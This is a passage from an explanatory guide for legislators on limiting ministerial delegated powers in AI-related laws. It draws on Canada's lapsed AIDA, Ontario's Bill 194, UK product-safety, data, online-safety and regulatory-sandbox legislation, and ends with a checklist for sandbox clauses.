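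Combining AI and privacy in one bill may have contributed more to the Act's failure than either subject did alone. A separate AI bill with a clear definition would not have needed agreement on the proposed privacy tribunal. It might still have failed, because the government lacked a majority and the parliamentary session ended early, but the committee could have voted on it.

Champagne had warned the committee that delay would leave AI systems unregulated for many more years. He was right, since Canada still has no general AI statute. His warning was a serious argument for accepting an imperfect bill, but it would have carried more weight if the government's own timetable had not added two years of delay.

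### Ontario passed a framework Act

Ontario's experience gives some idea of what might have happened if AIDA had passed. The province's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024, part of Bill 194, received Royal Assent on 25 November 2024, four days after the federal committee confirmed its pause. The Act deals with AI in the public sector, which AIDA largely left out, and can cover provincial ministries, municipalities, universities, hospitals, school boards and children's aid societies.

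The Act defines an AI system in terms close to the OECD's, much as Alex Sobel's UK amendment did, and regulations can add other systems. It also lists duties for public bodies, which would have to publish information about their use of AI, set up an accountability framework, manage the risks and provide human oversight.

But these duties apply only to the bodies and in the circumstances that regulations specify. Regulations also supply most of the duties' content and can prohibit particular uses of AI. Without these powers, the duties would not bind any school board or hospital.

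Ontario brought the Act's cyber security provisions into force in January 2025 but held back the AI provisions, which need both a commencement order and regulations before they bind anyone. Ontario's e-Laws website shows which sections are now in force and lists any regulations.

At that point, the AI provisions of Ontario's enacted statute gave people dealing with a public body no more protection than Canadians had from the federal bill that had just lapsed. Ontario's government had the advantage of being able to create binding duties without another vote on a bill, but members had approved a law on public sector AI without knowing which public bodies it would regulate.

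### Federal plans since AIDA

The federal government has not brought AIDA back. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the following month that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. His consultation on transparency in the summer of 2026 could lead to a bill. Its drafters could build on a clause in the 2023 amendments that requires AI systems to identify themselves, with an exception for labelled consumer products.

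Bill C-34, which covers social media and AI chatbots, is the closest thing to a successor to AIDA now before Parliament. It is much narrower, but its requirement that chatbot companies act "responsibly" leaves a gap like the one AIDA left with "high-impact".

The industry committee obtained the full text of Champagne's planned amendments, with a written reason for each, and the heritage committee could ask the minister, Marc Miller, for the same. It would help to ask while witnesses can still comment on the text. If the government already knows some of what it expects chatbot companies to do, members could put those expectations in a schedule, let cabinet update it subject to stated factors, and cap every penalty in the Act.

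## Setting limits on the power in the Act

Once a committee accepts that ministers need a power over part of an AI law, it has to decide how far that power should go. A Scottish Parliament committee concluded in March 2025 that where a law has to be flexible, the powers in it should be clear and well defined. Drafters can define key terms in the Act, state what ministers may use the power for, cap penalties, require consultation or set an end date for the power. Each method can fail, but members can usually spot the weakness in the wording before the bill passes.

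### A product safety Act that covers some AI

The UK's *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* is a good case because a committee objected to its powers, ministers defended them in writing, and the text then changed. The Act lets ministers make rules for most products sold or used in the UK, from toys to lifts, and for weights and measures (metrology). The main exclusions are food, aircraft, military equipment, medicines and medical devices.

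A product has to be "a tangible item", so the Act does not cover a chatbot that people open in a browser. But section 2 allows rules about a product's intangible components, including software, so ministers could regulate the AI model inside a talking toy or a home security camera. *Crucial developments in UK product legislation you may have missed*, a note by the law firm CMS, lists AI among the subjects that future reforms may address. A product presents a risk if it could endanger health or safety when used as intended or under reasonably foreseeable conditions. The text that left the Lords defined health to include mental health, so a talking toy that encouraged a child to self-harm would probably count.

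The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *2nd Report of Session 2024–25* (2024) called the bill's main clauses skeleton legislation and recommended removing them. The clauses contained almost nothing about how companies must make or sell products. Ministers did not have to consult anyone, apply any criteria or meet any conditions before making rules. The committee pointed out that an older power in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which the bill would replace, did require consultation.

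The committee also addressed the argument, which AI ministers may want to borrow, that new regulations would only replace old ones. Most UK product rules were already regulations, made under the European Communities Act 1972, but ministers could use that Act only to give effect to EU law. The new bill would let them make whatever product rules they liked.

Two ministers, Justin Madders and Lord Leong, refused to remove the clauses. They wrote in a letter, printed in the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *6th Report of Session 2024–25* (2024), that existing product regulations ran to more than 2,500 pages. They argued that the rules for cosmetics and pressure equipment had no common elements that an Act could contain, and that broad principles would leave companies unsure what the law required. They planned to update the existing rules step by step and admitted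 that their memorandum should have made this clear.

The 2,500 pages are a good reason for keeping toy standards out of an Act, but not for leaving out conditions on the power, since officials can write toy standards under a duty to consult as easily as without one. The claim about common elements is also doubtful, because the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 already required producers of most consumer goods to sell only safe ones. After questioning the ministers, the Lords committee accepted that the bill had to delegate some powers, but its *4th Report of Session 2024–25* (2024) said the committee remained "deeply concerned" that so little of the policy was in the bill.

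The Department for Business and Trade's *Supplementary Memorandum concerning the Delegated Powers in the Bill* explains the amendments the government proposed in February 2025. The table compares the first version of the bill with the House of Lords' *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [HL]*, printed in March after peers had agreed to the amendments.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Bill as it left the Lords |
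| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | No duty | Ministers must consult whoever they consider appropriate |
| Software and installers | Left unclear | Named in the text |
| Votes in Parliament | Needed for new offences, powers of entry, fees and some other matters | Also needed for the first rules on online marketplaces and on each new category of person |
| Acts that ministers could amend | Parts of several Acts, including the Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Mainly the old Acts on testing gun barrels, and this Act's definition of "online marketplace" |
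| Power to create criminal offences | Yes | Yes |

The Lords committee published its *15th Report* (2025) on these amendments on 21 February. Jerome Mayhew, an opposition MP, later quoted its verdict that the bill still involved "legislative power shifting to an unacceptable extent" to ministers (Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] Debate*). The bill became law on 21 July 2025 with its main powers intact, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 22nd July 2025* (2025).

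The committee therefore lost on the main point but won several limits. Members examining an AI bill might expect a similar result, and should have specific limits ready in case the government refuses to delete a clause. Early use of the Act seems to fit the ministers' promise of modest changes. The UK Parliament's undated list, *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 Work packageable things*, contains one set of regulations, on noise from outdoor equipment, but this is only weak evidence of what later ministers will do.

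### Definitions that ministers can adjust

If an Act defines a term itself, ministers cannot decide from scratch who has to obey the law, and members can amend the definition while it is in the bill. The product safety bill defined an "online marketplace", and peers worried that it might miss marketplaces inside larger services such as Facebook. The government changed the definition to include a feature of a service or part of a website.

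The department expected online selling to change in ways it could not predict, so Parliament also let ministers alter the definition, subject to a vote in both houses each time. But the clause sets no criteria for changes, so a minister could remove a large platform from the law as easily as add a new one.

Drafters could prevent this by limiting the power to the purpose for which it was given. An AI Act might let ministers change the definition of an "AI agent" only to take account of changes in how such systems work. A minister who narrowed the definition to please an industry would then risk losing in court, although the motive would be hard to prove. A committee can ask the department for an example of a change that the power should allow and one that it should not, and then check whether the clause would stop the second.

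### Lists that ministers can extend

A starting list gives companies more certainty than a general definition, because they can look up their product or use. But there is a risk that the government may write a short list and then use its shortness to justify a wide power to change it. This happened with the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, introduced under the previous government, which listed some purposes that would automatically count as legitimate reasons to process personal data. The department said it had started with a limited list and might need to act quickly if problems came to light.

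The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *10th Report of Session 2023–24* (2024) recommended removing the power. The committee reasoned that any new law can have unforeseen effects, so the possibility of such effects could not justify a power in one particular case. It also objected that the power was not limited to correcting mistakes, and that the grounds for using people's data were too central to leave to regulations.

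Powers to remove items from a list, or to make exceptions to a rule, need even more care. The Commercial Payments Bill set general rules on when businesses must pay each other, but let ministers exclude certain types of contract. Financial Institutions News (2026) quotes the same Lords committee's warning that the wider the exceptions, "the less will be the impact of the general rules". An AI Act could let ministers add high-risk uses by regulations but require a new Act to remove one. The list would then collect some outdated entries, but that is usually less harmful than a minister exempting a whole industry.

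Australia's Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended a different design in its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024). It proposed a dedicated Act on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The Act would define those uses by principles and add a non-exhaustive list of examples, including general-purpose models such as large language models.

Under the list that Canada's government proposed for AIDA in 2023, an unlisted use would have stayed outside the rules on high-impact systems until ministers added it. The Senate committee's list would be non-exhaustive, so an unlisted use could still be high-risk under the principles. If one of the principles covered serious effects on a person's housing, software that screens tenants would be high-risk even if the list mentioned only hiring and lending. A minister who never updated the list would therefore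 do less damage.

The drawback is that companies not on the list have to judge for themselves whether the principles apply, and may get it wrong. The design also fails if the bill leaves the principles to regulations, because ministers then control both parts. Putting general-purpose models on a list of uses is also awkward, because a strict reading would make a tool that summarises meetings high-risk because of the model behind it. But the senators had a reason for including these models, since some dangers, such as an agent breaking into other computers, come from what a model can do rather than from the job a user gives it.

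Two opposition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, argued in their *Dissenting report* that an AI policy should protect things like cyber security and intellectual property without infringing on the opportunities that AI presents.

The Australian Government (2026) replied in March, 16 months after the committee reported. It answered the three recommendations on high-risk uses together with nine others and did not mention the list. It said existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. It also described a new AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.8 million over four years and "will not be a regulator". Relying on existing laws avoids giving ministers an empty framework. But the government has since decided on mandatory standards for AI, and the bill for them will have to define whom they cover, so senators could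 propose their list again.

### Purposes, factors and prohibitions

A purpose clause stops ministers from using a power for something unrelated, and a court can enforce it. The product safety text allows regulations to reduce the risks of products, to make sure they work "efficiently or effectively", or to make sure that measuring devices are accurate. It defines risk in some detail but does not define "effectively", which a minister could use to justify rules on almost any aspect of a product's performance. This breadth may sometimes be useful, for example if a face-recognition doorbell works badly for people with dark skin. But a minister needs to meet only one of the purposes, so the power is as broad as the loosest one allows.

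A department sometimes intends a power for a narrow purpose but does not write that limit into the bill. In 2024 a railway bill included a power to repeal two of its own sections. The Department for Transport said it wanted to use the power only once those sections became obsolete. The clause did not include this condition, and the Lords delegated powers committee asked why.

A list of factors to consider limits a minister less than a stated purpose does. The product safety text says that ministers "must have regard to" social, environmental and economic impact before accepting compliance with EU rules in place of UK ones. A court can check that the minister considered these impacts, but will rarely question how much weight the minister gave them. Drafters can turn a factor into a test that must be met. For example, the Act might let a minister add a use of AI to the high-risk list only if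 published evidence shows that the use creates a significant risk of serious harm.

Flat prohibitions are the firmest limits. Under the text that left the Lords, product regulations cannot authorise inspectors to enter a home without a warrant, and no regulations can restrict the use of the pint for selling draught beer. A later minister who wanted beer sold only in litres would need a new Act. An AI Act could use similar wording to protect, for example, a person's right to appeal against an automated decision.

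### The power over "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains a prohibition of this kind and also a way round it. An organisation that takes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, such as refusing a loan, must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene and contest it. An earlier version, in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, would have let ministers "vary" these four safeguards. The department insisted that the power could not weaken them, but the Lords committee thought it could and asked for an explicit ban on doing so. Under the 2025 Act, regulations cannot amend the article containing the safeguards, but they can add measures, supplement the existing ones or declare that a particular measure is not good enough.

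However, the safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and ministers can specify in regulations which cases do or do not count as such involvement. Suppose a bank employee approves 400 computer-generated loan refusals a day with a click. If regulations counted this as meaningful involvement, the applicants would lose all four safeguards without any change to the article that contains them. Both houses would have to approve the regulations, but the Act sets no criteria that they must meet.

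The charity Public Law Project proposed a minimum that regulations could not alter. The reviewer would need the competence, training and authority to change the decision, and an analytical understanding of the data. These conditions address failures such as reviewers having no time to check a case or deferring to the computer out of habit. Baroness Jones had proposed the same wording in opposition. As a minister, she argued against defining the term in the bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

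Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* reports that the case for the power rests on "constantly emerging technologies" and changing expectations in society. New technology is a fair reason to let ministers add detail, because people may come to supervise AI systems in ways that nobody has designed yet. But it doesn't justify leaving the minimum standard for meaningful human involvement out of the Act, since a reviewer who has no authority to change a decision is not meaningfully involved in it, whatever the software. Society's expectations are a political question, and members could have settled the basic answer in the Act.

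### Penalties

If an Act states the maximum penalty, ministers cannot raise it without Parliament, and companies know the most they could face. The product safety text caps prison terms at two years for any offence that regulations create, but it does not cap civil fines. Companies cannot go to prison, so a cap on fines matters most to them, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows that drafters can write one. A cap high enough for the worst cases still permits ruinous fines for minor breaches, unless the Act also sets a lower cap for breaches such as late paperwork.

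The Lords committee also objected to ministers having any power to create offences, and said the department had not justified it. The ministers replied that offences written into earlier Acts had proved too broad to be clear, and that penalties have to match detailed duties. An offence of breaking a rule does need to refer to the rule, but the Act could still say which kinds of breach can be criminal. An AI bill might reserve prosecution for people who knowingly hide a serious incident and leave everything else to civil fines.

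### Consultation and reasons

A duty to consult stops ministers from making rules without hearing from anyone outside government, and a court can strike down regulations if ministers ignore the duty. Ministers first resisted putting one in the product safety bill because the right kind of consultation varies. Their review of the whole product safety system began with a call for evidence in 2021 and led to a full public consultation in 2023. Before they restrict a chemical in cosmetics, they ask for data, a scientific advisory group publishes an opinion, and officials then consult the industry. A public consultation on each chemical would achieve little.

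The product safety duty they later accepted lets the minister choose whom to consult, and Popat, Dilworth and Maxwell (2025), in *A new dawn*, expect that it will need further guidance. An AI Act could keep some flexibility but name a few bodies that ministers must always consult, such as the Information Commissioner, and require an open consultation whenever new rules would cover more people. The product safety duty also does not require ministers to publish reasons. If ministers had to publish the evidence for a rule and their answers to the main objections, members could test both before voting. Departments can satisfy such a requirement with stock phrases, so the Act should specify what the published statement must contain.

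### An expiry date on the power

An expiry date on a power forces ministers to return to Parliament and explain how they have used it. Some of ministers' Brexit-era powers to rewrite laws inherited from the EU expire in 2026. In *The quiet expiry of Brexit’s delegated powers*, Eccles and Chen expect this to give Parliament a greater role in reforming those laws.

An expiry date can also backfire. Ministers may rush out regulations in the last few months, and once the power expires, nobody can update the rules without a new Act. Something similar happened to the UK's cyber security regulations after Brexit, and Madders and Leong warned of the same result if Parliament removed ministers' powers over products. The text that left the Lords had no expiry date.

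For AI, Parliament could split the power so that ministers' ability to impose new duties ends after five years unless both houses renew it, while their ability to update technical details continues. This is separate from putting an expiry date on individual regulations. Renewal could become a formality, so the Act should require a review of how ministers have used the power to be published before the vote.

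### Codes, guidance, directions and technical standards

All these limits apply to regulations. Ministers and regulators can also shape what companies have to do through other documents, many of which Parliament never sees. They often have good reasons for using these documents, but a committee should find out what happens to anyone who ignores one.

| Document | How it can bind people in practice | Questions to ask |
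| --- | --- | --- |
| Code of practice | A licence, registration or legal defence may depend on following it | What does a company lose by ignoring it? Can either house reject it? |
| Guidance | Companies follow it to avoid trouble with the regulator | Does the duty make sense without it? Will it be ready before the duty starts? |
| Direction | A named company must obey or face a penalty | Could ministers send the same one to a whole industry? Must they publish it, and when does it end? |
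| Technical standard | Regulations may treat meeting it as compliance | Who writes it? Do later versions apply automatically? Can anyone read it for free? |

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill shows how a voluntary code can work like a law. The bill required ministers to publish a code for companies that verify people's identities online. No company had to follow it, but only companies certified as following it could join an official register, and only registered companies could obtain information about people from public authorities under the bill. The department did not want Parliament to scrutinise the code, partly because it might need to change the code quickly. The Lords committee replied that ministers can put rules into force at once and let Parliament examine them afterwards. It recommended that both houses vote on the code.

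Guidance has already become important for automated decisions. The new rules on them took full effect on 5 February 2026, and the Information Commissioner's Office opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A court can disagree with guidance, but a company without court decisions to rely on will probably treat it as the rule. A regulator is well placed to give examples of good human review, but Parliament should worry more if nobody can tell what the duty is until the guidance appears.

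Directions, like those in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, suit emergencies because a public rule might warn an attacker. But if ministers gave every AI developer the same direction, they would be making a general rule without regulations. An Act can prevent this by limiting each direction to a specific threat and a fixed period.

Technical standards are probably the most important of these documents for AI, since much of the law will depend on how companies test their models. Section 2 of the product safety Act lets regulations refer to a standard published by an outside body "as amended from time to time". A product that meets the standard can be presumed to comply. If the body later weakens its test for AI toys, the weaker test takes legal effect without a decision by ministers or Parliament. Companies can still prove compliance in other ways, and experts will usually write better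 tests than MPs. A sensible safeguard would let ministers suspend a new version and require them to tell Parliament about substantial changes.

The Act also lets regulations accept a product that meets EU requirements. Ministers told MPs that this would not mean following EU changes by default. The definition of relevant EU law covers laws that harmonise the conditions for selling products, which might include parts of the EU's AI Act. Members could ask whether the minister intends to use the power to accept products that meet those parts.

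Limits on ministers can also end up outside the Act. The UK Government's *Code of Conduct* (2025), produced for the Lords debate on 26 February 2025, set out checks and balances on how officials develop product safety policy and law. The government published it again the day after the bill became law. The text that left the Lords did not mention the code, so nothing in that text would stop a later minister from rewriting or dropping it. When a department offers a code like this while Parliament is considering a bill, a member can propose its most important promise as an amendment.

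## Checking powers to amend or suspend Acts of Parliament

If ministers have the power to amend an Act, they can change the limits it sets. For example, one clause of a bill might cap fines at £17 million, and another, forty clauses later, might let the minister raise the cap by regulations. This is called a Henry VIII power, after the king whose Statute of Proclamations of 1539 gave his proclamations the force of law.

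Many Henry VIII powers are harmless, such as those that let ministers correct cross-references or raise a penalty with inflation, but those in AI law can be much broader. In April 2026 the UK Parliament gave ministers the power to rewrite online safety law to cover chatbots. The next month the government announced a bill that would let it suspend other laws so that companies could test new products, including AI products.

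### Why relaxing a rule needs the same checks

Regulations that relax a rule can meet less opposition than regulations that add one, and ministers can present a power to relax rules as milder because it imposes no new duties. Suppose an Act requires a doctor to review every diagnosis that an AI system makes. If a minister used regulations to require a second review, hospitals and AI companies would notice the cost, complain to their MPs and perhaps go to court. If the minister suspended the existing review, the companies would be pleased and most patients would never hear about it.

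A power to relax rules tends to meet less opposition than a power to impose them, even when more is at stake. A suspension sets aside rules that members debated and voted for. For a patient whose scan an AI system misreads during a trial, it has the same effect as a repeal. Ministers can fairly reply that a suspension is temporary and a new duty usually isn't. That is a good reason to accept a power with a firm end date, but not a power to make the change permanent.

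### The power over AI chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain internet services to protect their UK users from illegal content, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. The Act covers chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content with each other, but it does not cover many chatbots that answer only from their own model.

On 2 March 2026 the government tabled a clause to close this gap in the Crime and Policing Bill. The clause is now section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets the Secretary of State amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act by regulations, apart from the section that defines harm. Regulations can, among other things:

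- apply the Act's duties on illegal content, or similar ones, to providers of AI services, including foreign providers with links to the UK
- change definitions, and repeal provisions of the Act
- exempt particular kinds of AI service from the new duties
- allow Ofcom to charge AI companies fees and fine them
- give the Secretary of State further powers to make regulations

The main limit on this power is its purpose. Ministers can amend the Act only "for or in connection with" reducing the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist the serious crimes that the Act lists as priority offences. A court could enforce this limit, so a minister could not use the power to regulate newspapers. But an "AI service" is any internet service with even a small part that can generate content using AI, so a supermarket website with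 a recipe assistant would qualify.

Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined the clause the day after it appeared. In *Round 2* (2026), he accepted that such powers are not necessarily wrong when technology moves quickly, but thought the safeguards insufficient. He doubted that members would have independent information about the regulations when they voted, since Ofcom sees its job as carrying out rules rather than proposing them. He also noticed that ministers could in principle create new criminal offences, and suggested an amendment to rule this out. The section as enacted does not include this exclusion.

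England and Fox's (2026) Hansard Society briefing, *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, pointed out that the word "includes" before the list of duties does not confine ministers to that list, and that regulations could give ministers further powers subject to weaker scrutiny than the original one. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, put the scale at "a third of the Online Safety Act" in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*.

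#### The government's reasons

In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the departments said they wanted to act soon after consulting, rather than wait for another suitable bill. They argued that they could not put detailed duties in the bill before they had the evidence, because chatbots work differently from search engines and social media. They also called the power "appropriately constrained and predictable", because the new duties would resemble ones already in the Act.

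These arguments are hard to reconcile. If the duties will resemble existing ones, drafters could have written a clause applying the existing ones to chatbots and used regulations only for the adjustments. England and Fox made much the same point, noting that Parliament had taken a strong interest in the detail of those duties when they applied to social media. If the duties will be substantially different, the power is much less predictable than the departments claimed.

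The same memorandum describes another Henry VIII power with a safer design. People convicted of child cruelty will have to keep the police informed of their address and other details. Ministers can add offences to the list that triggers this requirement, but they cannot remove any. The chatbot power has no similar protection for the existing Act.

#### How the Lords and its committees responded

The scrutiny committees did not get a proper chance to respond to the chatbot clause. The House of Lords Constitution Committee and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee both reported on the bill in 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 a whip, Lord Katz, proposed changes to several other powers, mainly to meet the committees' recommendations. But the latest committee report in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*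 (2026) is dated 15 December 2025, 77 days before the government tabled the clause.

Peers debated the clause on 18 March alongside a rival proposal from Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online. Her proposal would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain dangerous content or that nobody has assessed for that risk, punishable by up to five years in prison. She complained that the government's clause covered only illegal content and so left out much of what harms children. Officials had told her they had drafted the scope as widely as possible and meant to narrow it later, but they could not guarantee which services the final rules would cover (Parallel Parliament).

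Her objection about certainty is a good one, but in the same debate the Conservative spokesman, Lord Davies of Gower, pointed out problems with her own clauses. They did not make clear whether the engineer, the employee who released the product or the chief executive would be criminally liable, or whether Apple could be liable for listing the chatbot in its app store.

Davies disliked the government's clause even more, warning that a future Reform government could use it to remove all regulation of AI (Parallel Parliament). The purpose limit makes that unlikely, because a minister who scrapped the rules would struggle to show a court that this reduced harm. A minister could more easily defend a narrower change, such as a generous exemption for small firms, as a way to keep the rules workable. Lord Russell of Liverpool, who had served on the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, called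 the quality of much secondary legislation "lamentable" and said that recent regulations under the Online Safety Act had not impressed the committee.

The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones wanted four assurances before his party would consider supporting the clause. He asked ministers to accept a stricter procedure for major policy choices, make companies share technical documentation with Ofcom, remove the need to prove human intent behind AI-generated content, and promise not to change the law for services that do not use AI. The enacted text does not include the stricter procedure. Both houses must approve the regulations but cannot amend them.

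The government won the vote by 83 to 64, and Labour peers cast 81 of its 83 votes (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). Davies later complained that the House had voted "outrageously late" at night and that parliamentarians would have "no say" over the regulations (Parallel Parliament). The second complaint goes too far, since either house can refuse the regulations. Peers approved Kidron's offences the same day (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*), so the bill went back to the Commons with both approaches in it.

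#### The final text

MPs first considered the power on 14 April, as Lords amendment 367 (Parallel Parliament). The government resisted Kidron's offences and offered a progress report instead. Two days later, one peer told the Lords that such a report "will protect absolutely no one today" (Parallel Parliament). The minister said the offer would keep one coherent approach under the Online Safety Act and help Parliament scrutinise delivery (Parallel Parliament).

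The bill became law on 29 April with the power in it. Section 249 requires the Secretary of State to report on progress towards the regulations by 31 December 2026, unless a draft reaches Parliament first. The Act sets no deadline for making the regulations and no expiry date for the power. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) concluded that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

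A second Act passed on the same day shows that ministers could have accepted stricter terms. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets them restrict children's access to internet services, which could include chatbots. This power is also very wide, but the Secretary of State "must" use it after a consultation, with regulations due within 12 months. Under the part of the Act headed *Online safety etc*, those regulations can amend other Acts only to make consequential changes. Members considering a wide Henry VIII power in an AI bill could ask for a similar duty to make regulations by a deadline and the same limit on amending other Acts.

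### The Regulating for Growth Bill and AI Growth Labs

The chatbot power mainly adds duties, while the powers planned for the Regulating for Growth Bill would suspend duties through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules.

The idea began in October 2025, when UK ministers announced AI Growth Labs that would help companies test AI products (*New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI Growth Lab*, the government consulted on whether to run one central lab itself, overseen by a committee of regulators, or have a lead regulator run each lab. By March 2026 the minister in the Lords, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, was describing a "power to make rapid temporary amendments to regulation" (Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*). The King's Speech in May extended the plan to other fields, including medicines and self-steering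 ships.

#### How a sandbox would work

The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), guidance for businesses dated 8 July, sets out the intended steps. The government identifies a law that blocks a new product and legislates to create a sandbox. Businesses of any size can apply if their product is genuinely innovative, and each sandbox has its own entry rules. Successful applicants agree the scope and safeguards, then sell or test the product in the live market while officials monitor the trial. It has a time limit, and officials can pause or stop it if risks emerge. At the end, the government evaluates the evidence and decides whether to make the legal change permanent.

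As a hypothetical example, take the right to ask for a human to review a loan refusal that a bank made by automated means alone. Suppose four banks believe that an AI agent could handle these appeals faster and more fairly. The government might suspend this right for the four banks' customers for 12 months while the Information Commissioner's Office monitored complaints. Other banks would still have to provide a human reviewer.

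Unlike the four banks, their customers would not have volunteered. A borrower whose application was wrongly refused could lose a legal right without knowing she was in a trial. The guidance promises "clear responsibilities and protections" from the start, but does not say whether companies would have to tell customers about the trial or compensate them if it went wrong. It also does not rule out amending or suspending any particular Act, or set a maximum length for a trial.

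#### Making the change permanent

The government's briefing for the King's Speech promised that the bill would let successful changes "quickly be embedded permanently into law". Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* says this sounds like "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and expresses the hope that it is. Lord Davies had used the same phrase in March, but to condemn the chatbot clause.

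The guidance is less clear about how the government would make a change permanent. It says the government could "lay legislation", which might mean regulations or, less probably, a new bill. Members could amend a bill, for example to keep the right to a human for mortgages and drop it for overdrafts, but they could only accept or refuse regulations as the minister proposed them.

The case for the temporary half of the power is strong. An old rule may require a person to do something that an AI system could now do better, and nobody can test this while the rule applies. A trial with real customers should also produce better evidence than a consultation, in which companies mostly describe what they expect to happen. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has run a sandbox for about ten years. The Long Finance author considered a general power overdue, but warned that it could make regulation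 more complex. Companies have welcomed the plan too. An executive at the software firm Informatica told IT Brief UK that sandboxes could be among the UK's best ways to benefit economically from AI, although the firm has an obvious commercial interest in that.

A trial may still provide too little evidence to justify a permanent change. Suppose the AI agent makes a disastrous mistake in one appeal out of every 10,000. A trial with 2,000 appeals has about an 82% chance of showing no such mistake. If the system then handled a million appeals a year across all banks, it would make about 100 of these mistakes each year. Companies in a sandbox are also likely to behave unusually well, because officials are watching them and they want the rule removed.

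The regulators who judge the results may not be neutral either. Pinsent Masons reports that the same bill would strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth and let ministers issue "strategic steers" on how to support it. The duty is not supposed to undermine regulators' core objectives, such as safety. But a regulator that has received a steer from the minister who created the trial could find it awkward to report that the trial had failed.

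#### Lord Holmes's objection

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for a general AI Act, challenged the plan in the Lords on 26 March. He asked whether the government would use the King's Speech to bring forward an AI bill that would serve citizens, creators and consumers as well as innovators and investors. Baroness Lloyd replied that most AI systems are best regulated where people use them, and that the lab was for products that cut across regulators' boundaries (Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026)).

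Her answer explains why a lab might be useful but does not fully meet the objection. If existing sector laws are the UK's main protection against harm from AI, suspending one of them removes more protection than it would in a country that also has a general AI Act. Sandboxes may still be a good idea, but the bill should list the protections that stay in place during every trial.

#### What the committees have been able to examine

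On 8 July the government was still describing powers that it "will seek", so there was no bill for a committee to examine. Neither the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's report of 21 July nor its *8th Report* (2026), published on 4 September, covers the proposed powers. Until a bill and its delegated powers memorandum appear on Parliament's website, the guidance is best treated as a statement of intentions.

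If the government introduces the bill in the Commons, MPs could ask the committee for early advice, as it gave on the European Union (Withdrawal) Bill, or ask ministers to publish the clause in draft.

### Canada's exemptions for testing

The UK government's briefing cited Canada's "experimentation frameworks" and a scheme in Singapore as evidence that sandboxes attract investment, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*. Canada's federal government had sought a much broader power in Bill C-15, a budget implementation bill introduced in November 2025.

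Under that first version, a minister could by order exempt an organisation for up to three years from any provision of an Act for which the minister was responsible, except the Criminal Code. The minister had to believe that the exemption was in the public interest and would allow a test that could encourage innovation, competitiveness or economic growth. The minister responsible for federal privacy law could therefore have exempted one AI company from a privacy rule that still applied to its competitors.

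The Canadian design is better than the UK's plan in one way, because the power to exempt did not include a power to make the change permanent. It is weaker in other ways. It excludes only one Act, which leaves many others open to exemption, including laws on privacy and product safety, and members would not vote on each exemption. Members also have to consider the power alongside taxes and spending in a long budget bill, with no specialist committee to draw their attention to it. These details describe the bill as introduced, so drafters who want to borrow the wording should first check the final text and its safeguards on the Parliament of Canada's website.

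### A checklist for sandbox clauses

A member or clerk can test any sandbox clause against five points. All of them should be in the bill, because a later minister can drop a promise made in guidance.

1. Which Acts may ministers not touch? The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 barred ministers from using its main correcting power to amend the Human Rights Act 1998. An AI sandbox clause could protect that Act, equality law, the right to compensation and the sandbox clause itself. If a department objects to an Act on the list, it should explain which trial it has in mind.
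2. When does the trial end? The bill should set a maximum length and state whether ministers can extend it. One extension, with a vote, is usually enough. Otherwise a series of short trials can keep a rule suspended for ten years.
3. Who is taking part? Ministers should have to publish the name of each company, the rule that no longer applies to it and the conditions it accepted. Customers should learn that they are in a trial before they use the product. A clause that allows "any provider of AI services" to take part is a general exemption.
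4. Who publishes the results, and when? The measures of success should be public before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose them afterwards. The report should cover accidents, complaints and abandoned trials as well as benefits, and a body that did not run or promote the sandbox should write it.
5. What does Parliament vote on before the change becomes permanent? The old rule should return automatically when the trial ends, and no permanent change should take effect until both houses have had the report and approved it. If the change removes a right or protection that Parliament wrote into an Act, it should need a new bill, which members can amend.

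## Choosing the parliamentary procedure for the regulations

A bill that creates a power to make regulations normally also sets out how Parliament will deal with them. The choice of procedure affects how soon a rule can take effect, how long members have to stop it, and whether the government has to win a vote for the rule to survive or its opponents have to win one to defeat it.

### The UK procedures

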